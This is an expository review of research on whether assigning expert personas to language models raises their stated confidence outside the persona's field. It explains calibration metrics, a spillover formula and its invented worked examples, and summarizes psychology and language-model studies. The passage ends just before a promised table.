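# Confidence spillover when language models adopt expert personas outside their competence

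## What is being asked, and how confidence is measured

People often instruct large language models to answer as specialists. Suppose a model is told "You are an expert cardiologist", and a user then asks whether a freelancer can deduct the cost of a home office from income tax. The model answers and reports 90% confidence. Without the cardiologist instruction, it might have given the same answer and reported 80%. Cardiology has no bearing on tax, so nothing would justify the extra ten points. Confidence spillover occurs when an expert role makes a model more confident in a field the role does not cover, without a matching increase in accuracy.

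### Expert personas and why people use them

An expert persona, or expert role, is an instruction that tells a model to answer as a specialist in a named field. Users can type one into a question, and developers can put one in the system prompt, which *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) describes as the standing layer of instructions that a deployed model receives before any user turn. System prompts take precedence over what users type (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026, *Who Controls the Conversation?*). A developer who uses the system prompt chooses the role once, before users ask their questions, so a model told to answer as a cardiologist may be asked about tax.

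Roles are common in these prompts. Neumann and colleagues collected 1,309 system prompts, including 1,107 from chatbots that people had set up for a single purpose. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad, 2026) reports, citing that collection, that over 90% of the prompts contain role or identity instructions. This category includes "helpful assistant" as well as "expert cardiologist", so the share with an expert role must be smaller, and nobody seems to have counted it. In a different set of 407 mostly leaked prompts, Patsakis and colleagues assigned only 2.9% of the words to identity and persona, using a classifier they describe as noisy. The two figures are compatible because a role takes only a sentence or two, while the average chat-assistant prompt in the leaked set runs to more than 5,000 words.

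People assign roles partly to specify how a task should be done. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) extracted roles, including cardiologist, from logs of real conversations. They concluded that a request to analyse something "as an experienced security engineer" specifies criteria, priorities and a level of reasoning, not just a tone of voice. People also assign roles in the hope of getting better answers. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, listed "enhanced accuracy" among the reasons to assign a role in an earlier prompting guide, and said that the right role could turn the model into "your virtual domain expert". In its current guide, *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic makes the more modest claim that a role focuses the model's behaviour and tone.

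### Two meanings of "outside their competence"

"Outside their competence" can refer to the competence of the role or of the model. A role has a home domain, the field it is supposed to know. A cardiologist's home domain is cardiology, and tax law is clearly outside it. Adjacent domains are harder to place because they are related to the home domain but not part of it, as geometry is for an algebra expert. The model has its own strengths and weaknesses, which depend on its training and may not change at all when it is given a one-line role.

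A model playing a physicist may still know a good deal of law. If it answers 90% of contract-law questions correctly and says it is 90% sure of each answer, its confidence is accurate despite the role. Conversely, a model playing a cardiologist can be wrong about a rare drug interaction, and high confidence in that answer is an error, even though the question is in a cardiologist's field.

Research on fictional characters often judges an answer by what the character could know. *Staying In Character* (2026) describes a benchmark of 4,386 multiple-choice questions drawn from eight novels, each with a fifth option to decline. A model that picks the true answer fails if the character could not have known it at that point in the story. In *CHARM* (2026), a model playing Shakespeare is asked who taught Beth Harmon, a fictional chess prodigy, to play. Before an answer counts as a lapse, the model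 gets the same question in the role of Harmon, to check that the model itself can supply the fact. This standard suits character work, but it is easy to carry over by accident into calibration, where a correct answer counts as correct whatever persona the model is playing.

There is some evidence that a role does little to stop a model from using information available to it. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) used 480 scenes in which a character could not perceive some fact. To measure guessing, it paired each scene with a copy that changed only that fact. Across 11 open-weight models, characters used speech they could not understand 67 percentage points more often than guessing would explain, and speech they could not hear 72 points more often. Most of the models could state correctly what the character perceived. Five of six proprietary models rarely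 let characters use the hidden facts. Those facts were in the prompt, so the result applies only loosely to knowledge from training, but it is evidence against the idea that a model playing a physicist loses access to its knowledge of law.

High confidence outside the role's field is therefore no evidence of a fault until someone checks it against accuracy in that field.

### Three ways to read a model's confidence

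*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) groups existing methods for measuring a model's confidence into three types: asking the model how confident it is, reading the probabilities behind its answer, and checking whether it gives the same answer repeatedly.

**Stated confidence** is the probability of being right that the model reports in words or numbers. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, elicit it in several ways, most simply by asking for an answer and a confidence in one reply. The method works on models whose internals are closed, and it measures the confidence that users see. However, the reported numbers tend to cluster. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B favored values such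 as 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. Small models can be worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models of 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. If a model already reports 95% confidence, a persona can raise it by at most five points, so a small measured effect may just reflect this ceiling.

The wording of the confidence question also affects stated confidence. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compares seven phrasings that vary the scale, the key word ("probability", "certainty", "confidence") and the use of verbal categories. Stated confidence was less stable under these changes (a robustness score of 0.913) than under changes to the request for the answer (0.986). Comparisons between roles therefore need to use the same confidence question for every role.

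**Token-probability confidence** is calculated from the probabilities of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a model's answer. As it writes, the model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token. For a multiple-choice question, the score can be the probability of the chosen letter. For an answer of n tokens, *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean, (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n), so that long answers don't score lower merely for being long.

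These probabilities depend on all the text before the answer, including any persona. Across five models and four sets of questions, Kim and Kang kept each answer fixed and changed only the prompt before it. The mean token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Accuracy was unchanged because the answers were the same. Kim and Kang did not test personas, but their result means that a shift in token scores under a persona could come from the changed text alone.

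The term "token probability" is also used inconsistently. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses it for the probabilities of the digits in the model's confidence statement, averaged into one number. This is a finer-grained measure of stated confidence, and it differs from the quantity Kim and Kang compute.

**Confidence from repeated sampling** doesn't require the model to report its confidence or the researcher to have access to its internals. The researcher asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and measures how often the answers agree, so eight matching answers out of ten give a score of 0.8. Free-text answers must first be grouped by meaning. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes semantic entropy, a measure that groups the answers this way and then computes how widely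 the probability is spread over the groups. Sampling requires many runs per question, and a model can repeat the same mistake in every run. Steyvers and colleagues found that raw agreement scores overstated accuracy.

A persona might well raise the confidence a model states without changing how often its sampled answers agree, so any finding about spillover applies only to the measure used.

### Scoring confidence against accuracy

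Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. In a well-calibrated model, answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The table shows an invented example in which a model with no role in its prompt answers ten tax questions.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | right | 0.01 |
| 2 | 90% | right | 0.01 |
| 3 | 90% | right | 0.01 |
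| 4 | 90% | right | 0.01 |
| 5 | 90% | wrong | 0.81 |
| 6 | 80% | right | 0.04 |
| 7 | 80% | wrong | 0.64 |
| 8 | 80% | wrong | 0.64 |
| 9 | 45% | right | 0.30 |
| 10 | 45% | wrong | 0.20 |

Mean confidence is 78% and accuracy is 60%. The difference, 18 points, is the confidence gap; a positive gap means overconfidence.

Expected calibration error (ECE) puts answers of similar confidence into groups, takes the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages these differences in proportion to group size:

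ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |conf_b − acc_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. The answers given at 90% confidence make up half the total and are right 80% of the time, so their 10-point error contributes 5 points to ECE. Those at 80% are right one time in three and contribute 14 points, and those at 45% are right half the time and contribute 1 point. ECE is the sum, 20 points or 0.20. It is larger than the confidence gap because the last group is slightly underconfident, which adds to ECE but offsets some of the other groups' overconfidence in the gap.

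The Brier score is the mean of the squared errors in the last column, where the error is the distance between the stated confidence and 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and these ten answers score 0.27. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model does best by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is p and the model states c, the expected score is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c², which is smallest when c = p. *ConfTuner* (2025) builds a training method on this property, by which a model with a true chance of 0.667 does best by stating 67%.

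Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, also called AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For example, six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. If the right answer has higher confidence in 13 pairs and ties in 7, AUROC is (13 + 3.5)/24, or about 0.69, compared with 0.5 for chance.

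A model can be perfectly calibrated and have no discrimination. A model that stated 60% for every one of these questions would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.24, both better than those of the model in the table. But its AUROC would be 0.5, and its confidence would be useless for deciding which answers to check. For roles, the more important problem is that a study reporting only AUROC would miss a uniform rise in confidence. If a persona added eight points to the confidence of every answer in the table, the confidence gap would grow from 18 points to 26, but AUROC would stay at 0.69 because the order of the answers would not change.

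ECE also depends somewhat on how the researcher forms the groups, a limitation that Xu and colleagues acknowledge. The effect was small in Kim and Kang's data, where changing the ECE estimator moved their comparison of stated and token confidence by at most 0.027, compared with 0.287 for changing the prompt context.

### Measuring spillover

Let conf(p, d) be a model's mean confidence on questions from domain d when it plays role p, and acc(p, d) its accuracy on them. The no-role baseline, written "none", is the same model answering the same questions without a persona. For a domain outside the role's home domain,

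spillover(p, d) = [conf(p, d) − conf(none, d)] − [acc(p, d) − acc(none, d)]

This is how much the role changes the confidence gap. Subtracting the baseline removes any overconfidence the model already had about tax, and subtracting the change in accuracy avoids penalizing the role for confidence that is matched by real improvement. The formula therefore resolves the ambiguity about competence, because d is chosen so that the question falls outside the role's field, and the accuracy terms account for what the model knows.

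In the invented example, the model without a role answers 100 tax questions with a mean confidence of 78% and an accuracy of 60%. In the cardiologist role, its mean confidence is 86% and its accuracy is 59%. Spillover is (86 − 78) − (59 − 60) = 8 + 1 = 9 points. The table compares this result with two other effects the role could have had.

| Invented case | Confidence | Accuracy | Confidence gap | Spillover |
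|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 78 | 60 | 18 | baseline |
| Role raises confidence | 86 | 59 | 27 | 9 |
| Role lowers accuracy | 78 | 51 | 27 | 9 |
| Role raises both equally | 86 | 68 | 18 | 0 |

A positive spillover value can also improve calibration. If the model had started out underconfident, with a gap of −12, the same 9 points would bring it to −3. Readers therefore need to see the baseline gap alongside the spillover figure to tell whether calibration improved or worsened.

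Xu and colleagues use a score of the same form, which they call overplacement. They take the model's confidence minus its accuracy under a persona, then subtract the same difference for the model answering as itself. They found that expert personas raised stated confidence while accuracy stayed about the same, but the personas were always experts in the subject of the questions. Measuring spillover requires the same comparison with personas whose expertise doesn't match the subject.

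The two cases that score 9 in the table need different repairs. Where the role has raised confidence, training or correcting the confidence can fix nearly all of the problem. Steyvers and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini to report better-calibrated confidence, and its ECE on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 0.75 to 0.04. Accuracy across their within-domain tests barely changed (by 0.01, with a 95% interval from roughly zero to 0.03), which is the desired result when the role hasn't made the answers worse. Where the role has lowered accuracy, the same treatment would lower stated confidence to 51%, matching accuracy, but users would still get nine more wrong answers per hundred than with no persona. The repair there is to drop the role for such questions or assign one that doesn't make the answers worse.

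## Why a role might carry confidence into other fields

Xu and colleagues found that models are more confident under expert personas. Whether that extra confidence carries over to other subjects depends on its cause. Three explanations are plausible, and they lead to different predictions about how confidently a model playing a cardiologist will answer a tax question.

### Three predictions

Confidence may be part of an expert's manner. Specialists in textbooks, lectures and interviews tend to sound sure of themselves, and a model told to play one could pick up the tone along with the vocabulary. Because this tone isn't tied to a subject, the manner prediction is that stated confidence should rise about as much on tax questions as on cardiology questions.

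The portrayal prediction assumes that the model plays its role more carefully. A good cardiologist knows that tax law is outside their field and hesitates over tax questions. A model that portrays a cardiologist faithfully should therefore report less confidence on tax questions than it does with no role, even on those it can answer correctly. Models differed considerably in Zhang's experiments with fictional characters, so the prediction could hold for some models and fail for others.

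The knowledge prediction is that the model reports its internal estimate of whether its answer is right, whatever role it is playing. Its confidence on tax questions should then match the no-role baseline, unless the role changes its accuracy, in which case confidence and accuracy should rise or fall together.

The table shows how many points stated confidence would change from the baseline if accuracy stayed the same. The numbers are invented, and only their pattern matters. Because accuracy is fixed, the changes for kidney disease (an adjacent domain) and tax law equal the spillover.

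| Prediction | Cardiology | Kidney disease | Tax law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manner | +8 | +8 | +8 |
| Portrayal | +8 | −4 | −15 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If confidence rose on cardiology but not on tax, that would count against the manner prediction, provided baseline confidence on tax was low enough to rise. Confidence on tax at or above the baseline would count against the portrayal prediction. The knowledge prediction is the easiest to refute, because it fails if stated confidence shifts in either direction without a matching shift in accuracy. Token-probability confidence is a poorer test of the knowledge prediction because the prompt text alone can shift the scores, as Kim and Kang found.

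Averages can also mislead. If a role raised confidence by eight points on half of the tax questions and lowered it by eight points on the other half, the mean change would be zero, which would appear to support the knowledge prediction. Detecting these shifts would require looking at the change on each question.

### What human experts do outside their field

Philosophers have studied this problem in humans. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) applies its title term to experts who pass judgment in a field where they lack competence. One example is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. When studies found no such benefits, he accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless science.

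Ballantyne argues that experts who notice they are trespassing on another field have a reason to lower their confidence. Expertise in a field requires enough of its evidence and the skills to interpret it. If experts realize they lack either one, they have learned that they reached their answer unreliably. They should then be less sure of the answer, even though they have no direct evidence about whether it is true.

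Experts who judge questions in another field can keep their confidence only if that field has nothing relevant to offer, their own evidence already settles the question, or their skills carry over. Ballantyne thinks these defences rarely succeed and gives most attention to the last. Research on learning suggests that knowledge helps people less the further they get from the setting where they acquired it. In one study, historians and high-school students tried to explain the Battle of Lexington from conflicting documents. Specialists in American history did better than other historians, and the historians as a group did better than the students.

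So far this matches the cautious cardiologist of the portrayal prediction. But Ballantyne also expects many trespassers to stay confident, because people who know little about a field often lack the knowledge they would need to notice their mistakes (the Dunning-Kruger effect). Both halves of the argument are philosophical and include no data. A model's training text presumably contains many careful specialists and many who, like Pauling, were overconfident outside their field, and we can't tell from the argument which kind the model will imitate.

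Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, are somewhat more permissive. They think trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognize, but that a justified trespasser must also have a good sense of how and to whom to defer. A model playing a cardiologist who defers in this way might answer the tax question and suggest checking with an accountant. A study that recorded only a confidence number could miss that suggestion.

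A model playing a cardiologist may know tax law well, so modesty about tax that suits a human cardiologist can be an error in the model. If the model answers 90% of tax questions correctly but reports 70% confidence in the role, its confidence is 20 points too low, even though the portrayal is convincing. A faithful portrayal would improve calibration only where the model was already overconfident.

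Many questions also belong to several fields at once; Ballantyne calls them hybridized. Explaining the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, for example, takes palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Such questions make the three predictions harder to test. Whether a patient can deduct the cost of a home heart monitor is mainly a tax question, but the answer might depend on whether the device is medically necessary. If the cardiologist role raised confidence there, it would be hard to say whether the extra confidence had spread beyond cardiology.

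### Feeling like an expert

An expert role describes a model as knowledgeable without teaching it anything. Psychologists have done something similar to people. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) studied overclaiming, or claiming to know things that don't exist. In *Experts are especially prone to claiming they know more than they do*, Fradera (2015) counts five studies with 570 participants.

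The Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge* describes one set of experiments in which 100 people rated their general knowledge of personal finance and their knowledge of 15 finance terms. Twelve terms were real, such as "home equity", and three were invented: "pre-rated stocks", "fixed-rate deduction" and "annualized credit". The more people thought they knew about finance, the more knowledge of the invented terms they claimed, regardless of how much they actually knew.

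To test whether people were just showing off, the researchers warned a group of 49 that some of the terms on a list were fake. The warning made them more cautious overall, as Fradera notes, but those who rated their own knowledge highly still claimed more familiarity with the fake terms than the others did.

The closest parallel to assigning a role is an experiment that changed people's sense of their own expertise. The researchers randomly assigned participants to an easy quiz about famous US cities, a hard quiz about obscure places, or no quiz. Those who took the easy quiz rated their knowledge of US geography more highly than the other groups. They were also more likely to claim knowledge of places that don't exist, such as Cashmere, Oregon.

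A feeling of expertise can therefore raise people's confidence even when they have learned almost nothing. But the easy quiz and the invented places both concerned geography. When the researchers compared subjects, people who thought they knew biology overclaimed about biology in particular, and this held after the researchers controlled for confidence in general knowledge. If assigned roles work the same way, a cardiologist role should raise confidence on cardiology questions and leave it near the baseline on tax questions. That would be a calibration problem in the home domain without spillover, and none of the three predictions matches it.

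Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024), in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, found that true experts were less likely to overclaim, while people who perceived themselves as experts were more likely to. In *Learning More Than You Can Know*, students who took an introductory finance class claimed more familiarity with bogus finance terms than a control class did, and were more confident that they could answer questions about those terms, even with incentives at stake. A one-line role supplies less knowledge than an introductory class, so it resembles self-perceived expertise more than real expertise.

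Even real experts can be very confident when they are wrong. The Templeton Foundation's *The Overconfidence Game* describes experiments by Han and Dunning with experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. On average, the experts were less overconfident than non-experts because they got more answers right, but on the questions they got wrong, they were at least as confident. High confidence does limited harm in a field where the expert is usually right. If a model answered tax questions with the same confidence but no gain in accuracy, that would be the kind of spillover the manner prediction describes.

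### Transitive expert error

*Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (Mars, 2026) proposes a theory of errors at the borders between fields. The paper draws on earlier research on expertise and reports no new data. Transitive expert error occurs when experts apply reasoning that is sound in their own field to a problem that looks similar but works differently.

Mars identifies two mechanisms. The first is surface similarity. Familiar words and patterns lead experts to interpret a problem in their usual way, without feeling uncertain. Specialists in infectious disease and in finance both talk about "transmission", for example, but a virus and a market shock spread by different means. The second mechanism is persisting authority. Audiences treat expertise as general, institutions want quick opinions, and admitting ignorance hurts experts professionally. Feedback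 on bad judgments often arrives late or not at all, so experts have few chances to learn where their competence ends.

Mars's main example is the 2008 financial crisis. Analysts trained in physics, mathematics and engineering had built models for pricing derivatives and managing risk. The mathematics did match, since the Black-Scholes-Merton model of option prices uses the heat equation from physics. But traders, unlike particles, change their behavior in response to a model.

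Where the similarity is misleading, the theory predicts that experts will do worse than novices on the same problems while feeling surer of their answers, which is a more specific prediction than general overconfidence. It also suggests that a cardiologist role should cause more trouble on kidney disease, which shares much of its vocabulary with cardiology, than on tax law. The trouble would then peak in the adjacent domain, rather than rise evenly across domains as it would under the manner prediction.

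Ballantyne uses the Dunning-Kruger effect to explain why experts stay confident when they judge questions outside their field. Mars regards the effect as largely a statistical artifact, because scores at both extremes drift toward the average when researchers compare self-assessments with test results. The geography experiment avoids this problem because it compared randomly assigned groups.

The theory is difficult to apply to a model with an assigned role. Mars makes legitimate expertise a precondition, because the error comes from habits of recognition that experts spend years acquiring and that work well in their own field. A sentence in a prompt gives a model no new habits. Mars also compares experts with novices, who know different things, whereas a model has had the same training with or without a role.

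Surface similarity could still contribute. The role might make the model draw more on the cardiology it learned in training, and so read an ambiguous word in its medical sense. For example, "compliance" can mean the stretchiness of an artery or obedience to tax rules. Such a misreading would lower accuracy while confidence stayed high, and the spillover formula would include that loss of accuracy.

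The case for persisting authority is weaker, because a prompt doesn't give a model a real career, credentials or reputation. At most, the model might have learned from human writing that people with titles rarely hedge, but that explanation is the same as the manner prediction.

Mars extends the theory to AI, but only to systems that route each input to one of several specialized parts. In mixture-of-experts models, for example, the "experts" are subnetworks, not personas. A question about how a net handles a sudden load might go to a part specialized in computer networks only because of its wording. Mars presents such failures as theoretical illustrations that need testing in real systems.

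### Components that inflate stated confidence

The knowledge prediction assumes that stated confidence reflects an internal estimate of whether the answer is right. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) found evidence against this in small models. They tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on three sets of factual questions and partly checked the results on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each model answered a question and then, in a separate step, rated its confidence from 0 to 99.

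For each wrong answer, the researchers copied the conversation and replaced only the model's answer with the correct one. They then measured how strongly the model favored high confidence numbers (70 and above) over low ones (30 and below) just before it gave its rating. To find the source of the inflation, they selected the cases in which the swap sharply reduced this preference and traced the difference back through the network.

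Removing the 3,000 most important connections in each network, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74 to 79% of the preference for high numbers in the four combinations of model and question set tested. The responsible components were mostly in the middle and late layers, and they varied little between question sets. In the smaller Qwen model, eight of the top ten components for PopQA, a set of factual trivia, were also in the top ten for both of the other sets.

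The researchers then intervened on the top ten components while the model was rating its confidence. One method, steering, subtracts a fraction of the activity associated with overconfidence. The other overwrites each component's activity with an average from the conversations with swapped answers. On PopQA, steering cut Qwen's ECE from 0.492 to 0.111, and overwriting cut Llama's from 0.570 to 0.018. The gains were smaller on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, where the best settings cut ECE by 33% for Qwen and 57% for Llama.

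The ECE figure overstates how well overwriting worked. On the same Llama test, steering at medium strength gave a higher ECE (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146, against 0.161 for overwriting). Overwriting therefore seems to have removed some of the information that separates right answers from wrong ones.

The most telling test of the knowledge prediction is a control experiment with Qwen on PopQA. Replacing the model's wrong answer with the correct one reduced the preference for high numbers by 8.50 on the researchers' scale. Replacing it with another equally plausible wrong answer reduced the preference by 7.71, and an unrelated phrase of similar length reduced it by 8.68. The components respond to the model's own answer, and whether that answer is true makes little difference.

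This weakens the knowledge prediction, at least for stated confidence in models of this size, which are tiny by current standards. It also suggests how the manner prediction could hold. Much the same components inflate confidence across trivia and academic subjects, so a role that acted on them would probably raise confidence in many fields at once. But Zhao and colleagues didn't assign the models an expert role, so their results don't show whether a role acts on these components. Repeating the tracing with and without a persona would test this directly.

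### Endorsements from higher-ranked experts

Models also give weight to other people's titles. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, tested 11 models of up to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine. Each question appeared once on its own and eight times with an added line saying that a person of one of four ranks favored a particular answer. At each rank, the person endorsed the correct answer in one version and a wrong answer in the other.

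The table shows how wrong endorsements affected an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Its accuracy without an endorsement was 54.3%. Confidence is measured here by entropy, which is how evenly the model spreads probability over the answer options, so lower entropy means higher confidence.

| Who endorsed the wrong answer | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in entropy |
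|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −1.9 | +0.131 |
| Third-year medical student | −3.3 | +0.110 |
| Chief medical resident | −9.3 | +0.109 |
| Board-certified physician | −35.6 | −0.261 |

When one of the three lower ranks endorsed a wrong answer, the model became slightly less confident. When the physician did, the model became more confident while its accuracy fell to about 19%, so most of the added confidence must have gone to wrong answers.

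Not every model showed this gradient. On the same questions, Qwen-2.5-14B scored 18 points higher when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer than when nobody endorsed anything. A wrong hint is unlikely to improve a model's ability to answer correctly, so the prompt without an endorsement probably underestimated this model's ability. That also makes its other changes hard to interpret.

Mammen and colleagues also looked for a representation of expertise inside the models. They compared a model's internal activity on correct answers written in the style of a professor and in the style of a high-school student, none of which contained titles. When they subtracted the difference from a model's activity, wrong endorsements from physicians lowered its accuracy less. Models therefore seem to represent expert style and expert titles in partly the same way, which would help a role bring an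 expert's tone with it, as assumed in the manner prediction.

However, the steering test measured accuracy rather than confidence, and the expert in these experiments was always someone other than the model. A model that defers to a physician's answer may not become more confident in its own answer when the prompt calls it a physician.

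## Experiments on accuracy under matched and mismatched expert roles

A model's extra confidence outside its role's field counts as spillover only if its accuracy doesn't rise to match. Researchers have tested how roles affect accuracy far more thoroughly than how they affect confidence.

### From early gains to null results

By June 2023, a popular prompting guide on Reddit was recommending the phrase "Act as a" followed by a role. Academic papers soon reported that roles improved performance. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 papers that used personas to improve performance. The personas included medical specialists for exam questions, programmers for writing code, and a coin for a task about coin flips.

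Much of this early evidence was weak. Fifteen of the 21 papers tested only OpenAI models, often without naming the model, and several had no persona-free baseline. Kassis (2026), in *Scientific Agents*, cites one of these, a 2023 study by Salewski and colleagues, as evidence that personas from the relevant field outperform personas from other fields. Without that baseline, such a result can't show whether the matched role helped or the mismatched role hurt performance.

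*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) compared 162 roles with a baseline of the question alone, using nine open-weight models and 2,410 multiple-choice questions from 26 MMLU subjects. Of these roles, 112 were occupations and the rest were relationships such as "mother" or "friend". No role did significantly better than the baseline, and a few did worse.

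Zheng and colleagues also labeled each pairing of role and question as in-domain, such as a lawyer role with a legal question, or out-of-domain, such as a doctor role with the same question. In-domain roles were more accurate by 0.4 percentage points (a coefficient of 0.004), or about one question in 250.

Picking the best role for each question after seeing the results, however, raised accuracy considerably. Some of that gain must be luck, because 162 attempts at a four-option question will often include a right answer. Most methods for predicting the best role in advance did only slightly better than choosing a role at random, and on a Qwen model they did worse.

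A role can change many of a model's answers without changing its average score, so a study of confidence can't assume that the answers are the same because the score is. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) gave seven models 162 personas and compared them with 30 rewordings of "a helpful assistant". For every model and dataset, results varied more across the personas than across the rewordings.

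### Accuracy by degree of domain match

Luz de Araujo and colleagues asked how a persona should affect accuracy, then tested whether it had that effect in nine open-weight models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The 27 tasks, which contained 21,575 questions in total, were 14 subjects from MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), seven fields of competition mathematics from the MATH dataset, four reasoning tasks, a set of grade-school math problems, and a set of questions about common misconceptions.

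Their first metric, Expertise Advantage, compares an expert persona in the task's own field with no persona. If M(p, T) is the share of task T that the model answers correctly in persona p, and ∅ stands for no persona, then

Expertise Advantage = M(p, T) − M(∅, T)

This difference should be zero or positive, since telling a model that it is a mathematics expert shouldn't make it worse at mathematics. The same subtraction for an expert from another field gives the accuracy term in the spillover formula.

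The second metric, Robustness, covers personas whose details have nothing to do with the task, such as a name or a favorite color. It takes the worst result in the group:

Robustness = min over irrelevant personas p of [M(p, T) − M(∅, T)]

A robust model scores zero. The third metric, Fidelity, measures whether personas rank in the order their descriptions imply:

Fidelity = τ(expected order, observed order)

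Here τ is Kendall's rank correlation, the number of pairs in the expected order minus the number in the reverse order, divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose a model answers geometry questions as a law expert, an algebra expert and a geometry expert, and scores 61%, 60% and 62%. The expected order, from lowest to highest, is law, algebra, geometry. Two of the three pairs are in this order and one is reversed, so τ is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. τ does not depend on the size of the differences, but Luz de Araujo and colleagues counted a τ value only when its 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

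That example uses their three degrees of domain match:

- An in-domain expert has the task's own field, such as a geometry expert on geometry.
- A related-domain expert comes from a neighboring field. For MATH, this means the other six fields in the dataset. For MMLU-Pro, it means other subjects in the same broad group, so an engineering expert counts as related on chemistry questions.
- An out-of-domain expert comes from somewhere else entirely, such as a law expert on algebra or a quantum mechanics expert on common misconceptions.

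These correspond to a role's home domain, its adjacent domains and all more distant domains, although engineering and chemistry are much further apart than cardiology and kidney disease.

Matching the expert's domain to the task made very little difference to accuracy. In a regression across models and tasks, each step toward the task's own field added about 0.2 percentage points. Going from an out-of-domain to an in-domain expert takes two steps, for a gain of about 0.4 points, which agrees with the figure from Zheng and colleagues. On most individual tasks, Fidelity to domain match wasn't significant, and all three kinds of expert performed about equally well. Larger models followed the expected order somewhat more often.

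Expert roles in the right field usually did not reduce accuracy. Depending on the model and the type of expert, Expertise Advantage was positive or non-significant on 78% to 100% of tasks. Simple hand-written roles such as "You are an expert in math" had no significant effect on average. Significant gains came from roles that another model wrote for each question, such as an expert in elastic collisions for a question about colliding carts. Even these roles sometimes lowered accuracy. With the narrowest kind of expert, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model got worse on 22% of tasks, twice as many as it improved on.

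High Fidelity isn't always desirable, since a model that scored a perfect 1 on domain match would be less accurate on algebra when playing a law expert than when playing an algebra expert. Domain match has only a tiny effect on accuracy, so a mismatched role doesn't justify changing the model's confidence.

### Irrelevant details and prompts meant to fix them

Names and favorite colors had larger effects than expertise did. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave the models 12 names and six colors, with prompts as short as "Your favorite color is green". These details significantly changed performance on 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of detail, and the largest drop was almost 30 points. Scale didn't reduce this sensitivity, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model was among the most affected.

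Taking the worst of 12 names exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the minimum of 12 noisy differences tends to be negative even if names have no effect. But irrelevant personas also lowered performance significantly in the regression, which doesn't depend on the worst case.

Comparing one cardiologist prompt with no prompt isn't enough to isolate spillover. If accuracy on tax questions fell by three points, the cause might be the cardiologist role or any statement about who the model is.

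Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tried three prompts to make personas behave as they should. The first, Instruction, told the model to use the persona's specialized knowledge, match its expected knowledge level and field, and keep irrelevant attributes from affecting the answer. The second, Refine, had the model answer with no persona and then revise that answer in the persona. The third combined the two.

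In the two models with at least 70 billion parameters, these prompts brought Robustness closer to zero and kept the benefits of expert personas. In smaller models, they increased the number of tasks on which expert and irrelevant personas reduced accuracy. Fidelity didn't improve consistently at any model size and often declined, especially with the two prompts that involved revision. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the first answer acts as an anchor. Anchoring would help anyone who wants a role to change an answer's manner but not its content, at least with a large model.

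### Larger losses on MMLU

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found bigger effects. Eight of their 12 personas were experts in areas such as mathematics, coding and the humanities, and four were defined by behavior, such as a critic and a safety monitor. Each came in three lengths, from a label of about five tokens ("You are a mathematician") to a description of about 150. They tested six models: three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, one mixture-of-experts model, and two "reasoning-distilled" models, trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model.

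On the full MMLU test of 14,042 questions, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with the shortest personas and 66.3% with the longest. Judging by the baseline, these figures appear to be for Qwen2.5-7B alone. Hu and colleagues think that a persona may shift a model toward following instructions and away from recalling facts, and that longer personas do this more strongly.

They also compared matched personas with the average of all 12 on five of the models. The table shows MMLU accuracy in percent.

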